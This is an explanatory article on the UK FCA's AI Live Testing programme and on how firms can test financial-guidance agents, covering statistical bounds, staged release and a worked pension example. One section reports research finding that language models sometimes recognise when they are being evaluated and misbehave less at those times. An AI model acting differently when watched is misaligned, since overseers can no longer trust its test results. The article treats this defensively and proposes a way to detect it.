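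The FCA's definition of an AI system includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the people who oversee it, the methods of evaluation, and the controls on inputs and outputs. A firm that materially changes its use of AI must discuss the change with the FCA, and the FCA can end the firm's participation at any time. The requirement to discuss changes is sensible because results for one harness may not hold for another.

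Taking part in the programme doesn't certify that a system is safe, because the firm runs the tests itself and the programme excludes auditing and technical certification. The FCA may also waive or modify a rule for a participant, so a service could do well under conditions that other firms don't have.

### Participants and published findings

Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, the pensions arm of Lloyds Banking Group. Their projects included helping people resolve debts and providing financial advice, according to the FCA's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely*. In April 2026, the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows again. This group's projects include credit score insights, payments made by agents, and "targeted support" for investments.

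Some participants are therefore testing services that help customers with financial decisions. But neither announcement matches projects to firms, so it is unclear which ones they are, or whether the "financial advice" in the first group was advice in the legal sense.

In the UK, a firm giving regulated investment advice recommends a particular product or action to a particular person. A firm giving guidance explains the options and leaves the choice to the customer. Targeted support is a newer category between the two, in which a firm suggests something designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances.

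These distinctions affect what protection customers have, though customers may not notice them. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that tools giving general information are currently unregulated and that the regulatory boundary may eventually have to move (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA had already committed to reviewing the boundary within three to six months (A&O Shearman, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from a general-purpose AI tool (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026).

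An agent can also drift from guidance into advice without any single message crossing the boundary. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, generated conversations about investments and had a language model judge whether each one, as a whole, contained advice. When the conversation built up to an explicit recommendation, the judge caught 92% of the five-turn conversations and 75% of the ten-turn ones. When several harmless-looking answers added up to advice, it caught only 54% and 42%, respectively. Showing the judge similar labelled examples raised the last two figures to 83% and 84%.

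Language models both wrote and labelled these conversations, so some of the labels may be wrong. In one example, the assistant only explains how bonds work and how to spread risk, which a lawyer might well call education rather than advice. Li and colleagues also report only the share of advisory conversations that the judge flagged, and a judge that flagged every conversation would score 100% on this measure.

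The FCA hasn't yet published an evaluation of the live tests. It has postponed its report from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. In November 2026, the FCA still listed the programme as part of its AI Lab. That month it also published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

The closest thing to findings so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from October that draws partly on the live tests. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had assumed customers would understand what their AI wrote. Another firm first tested its reworded complaint replies on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who should deal with problems. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA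 warned against relying on language models to identify vulnerable customers without proper tests. These examples can help a firm plan a test, but they don't show how often financial agents fail.

### Rules for advice given by software

Software has given investment advice for years. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) explains that robo-advisers use a questionnaire to ask clients about their goals and attitude to risk, then build and manage a portfolio. Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to these services instead of writing separate rules. The FCA takes the same approach to AI, and firms remain responsible for what happens to their customers. MPs criticised UK financial regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, but the Bank of England rejected that description, according to Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA’s AI testing initiative*.

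In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Advisers and brokers must also supervise their business and keep records. In 2017, Commission staff advised robo-advisers to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information, how they handle inconsistent answers, and how they test their software before and after launch.

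The EU directive MiFID II requires firms to assess whether an investment suits a client before they recommend it, and to keep records. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/565, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for that assessment. The European Securities and Markets Authority also expects firms to document their test plans, test cases and results.

None of these rules sets a benchmark score that proves compliance. A score can be part of a firm's testing record, and the FCA reviews pre-deployment tests in AI Live Testing. But the rules also cover matters a benchmark may leave out, such as conflicts of interest. Feng and colleagues point out that robo-advisers often favour funds run by the same company. An agent that always chose a suitable but expensive in-house fund could pass every suitability test and still breach a best-interest duty.

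Some firms want a clearer standard. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or they needed 95%, and whether an AI system had to beat human staff or only match them. Some wanted the regulator to support standard benchmarks for finance. The FCA replied only that it would consider the suggestions.

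### How much a clean record proves

A few respondents also warned the FCA that rare but serious failures are hard to test for. Suppose an agent harms a customer with probability p in each conversation. The chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

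(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

If an agent completes n test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1%. If 100,000 customers then used the agent once each, it could harm as many as 1,000 of them. The firm would need 30,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

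The number of trials can be smaller than it looks. Repeated runs of one script aren't independent, so if 30 scripts are run ten times each with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate may be about 10% instead of 1%. Similarly, if 5% of the customers in 300 varied conversations are in financial difficulty, the test includes only 15 of them. Seeing no failures with those 15 is compatible with a failure rate of about 18% for that group.

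The calculation also assumes that the firm notices every failure. If the scorer catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s). The unaided judge in Li and colleagues' study caught 42% of the harder ten-turn conversations. If a firm used it to look for unauthorised advice, and it caught failures at the same rate but flagged nothing in 300 conversations, the bound would be 2.4% instead of 1%. If the firm changes the agent to fix a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

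### Tests between simulation and full release

The bound applies only if the trials resemble the conversations the agent will have with customers, so a firm has good reason to test on real conversations as early as it safely can. It can start before the agent talks to anyone.

In a replay, the firm gives the agent a past conversation up to a certain point and examines its next reply. The agent responds to real customers' messages, which are shorter and vaguer than a simulated customer's. But the rest of the conversation is fixed, so if the agent asks a better question than the human adviser did, the record contains no answer to it. Replays can therefore test individual replies but not how well the agent would handle a whole conversation. Past customers may also have had different concerns from current ones, for example because interest rates were lower.

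The agent can also work unseen beside human staff. It receives each live message and drafts a reply, but the customer sees only the human's reply. The requests, prices and account details are current, but the customer never reacts to the agent, and gives most of the facts in answer to the human's questions. The agent must be unable to change any records, because it might otherwise repeat a payment that the human has already sent, so this method doesn't test for errors in carrying out transactions.

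In a limited release with human review, a small number of customers deal with the agent, and a specialist approves each reply before it goes out. This test shows how real customers respond to the agent's questions and explanations, but only a limited group takes part, and they see only approved replies. Approval takes time, so impatient customers may leave, and a specialist who has approved 200 good replies may stop reading carefully. The firm can measure how carefully specialists review replies by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.

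Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out.

The choice of customers also matters. Lloyds tried an AI financial assistant on thousands of its own staff, according to Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026). Staff have real money and real questions, but they probably know more about banking than most customers and are less likely to be out of work. Nubank's A/B tests used its ordinary customers.

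A small release limits the number of customers an agent can harm, but it may not reveal rare harms. If an agent harmed 1% of customers, releasing it to 1,000 people without human review would harm about 10 of them, and there would almost certainly be at least one case for the firm to find. If it harmed 1 in 10,000, the same release would have only about a 10% chance of harming anyone.

### Agents that recognise a test

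A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and misbehaved less in those cases. Anthropic described similar remarks in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded that models were distinguishing tests from deployment more often than before.

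The laboratories mostly tested whether models could be tempted into deception or other serious misconduct, so their results don't show whether an agent would explain a pension differently in a test. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, error-free results make it look safer than it is. Simulated customers may be easy to recognise because they write longer and politer messages than real ones. A firm could check whether its agent makes fewer errors when it recognises a test by sending it the same requests with and without obvious signs of one, such as invented names and round account balances, and comparing the error rates. Replays and parallel running also help because they use real customers' messages.

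### An evidence file for a pension-guidance agent

Suppose a UK pension provider wants an agent to explain to customers over 55 how they can take money from a defined contribution pension, whose value depends on what they paid in and how their investments performed. They can usually take a quarter of it tax-free. They can leave the rest invested, withdraw it, or use it to buy an annuity, which pays a guaranteed income for life. The agent may explain these options but must not recommend one. All the figures below are invented.

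The provider claims that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations. The provider counts it as a serious error if the agent makes a false statement that could cost the customer money permanently, makes a recommendation, or fails to hand over to a human when the rules require it. For example, the agent might tell a customer that she would lose nothing by cashing in a pension with a guaranteed annuity rate, or fail to hand over to a human when she mentions that a stranger is urging her to withdraw everything.

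| Test | Serious errors | 95% upper bound | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 different simulated customers, half of whom leave out an important fact | 0 | 0.75% of conversations | Real customers |
| One reply in each of 600 past conversations | 0 | 0.50% of replies | Whole conversations |
| One unseen draft in each of 1,000 live conversations | 1 | 0.47% of drafts | Customers' reactions to the agent |
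| 1,500 live conversations in which specialists approve every reply | 2 conversations, both errors stopped | 0.42% of conversations | The agent without approval |

The replay and the unseen drafts measure errors per reply, so they support the claim less strongly than they appear to. If a conversation contains six replies, an error rate of 0.5% per reply could mean a serious error in up to 3% of conversations. The limited release provides the strongest evidence. The provider also planted 100 known errors there, and the specialists caught 95. Dividing 0.42% by 0.95 to account for missed errors gives a bound of 0.44%, which still supports the claim.

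The agent might do worse without the specialists, who also corrected small mistakes that could have led to serious ones. Only 75 of the 1,500 customers had debts or poor health, so even if the agent made no serious mistakes with them, its true rate of serious mistakes for that group could be as high as about 4%. No one yet knows how the customers' decisions will turn out, because someone who withdraws too much at 60 may not run short of money until 80.

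The provider therefore releases the agent without prior approval to a tenth of eligible customers, or about 4,000 conversations a year. At the upper bound of 0.44%, about 18 of these would contain a serious error. Customers with debts, poor health or a guaranteed annuity rate go straight to a human. The agent can't move money, and anyone who wants to make a withdrawal has to speak to staff first. During that call, staff can correct an error before the customer acts on it. They can also check whether the customer understood the guidance, which none of the four tests measured.

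Specialists then review 600 randomly chosen conversations each quarter, and the provider suspends the agent if they find six or more serious errors. If the serious error rate were 0.5%, they would expect to find three, and chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 8% of quarters. At a rate of 2%, the agent would be suspended in about 98% of quarters, but at 1% it would be suspended in only about 55%, so the provider could easily miss a doubling of the error rate for several months.

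The provider suspends the agent immediately if an error causes a customer an irreversible loss, or if the same serious error occurs twice. It reports significant failures and near misses to the FCA, which wants firms' incident reporting to cover both, according to The Paypers. If the provider changes the model, instructions or tools, or if the government changes pension tax rules, specialists go back to approving every reply until the provider has repeated the tests.
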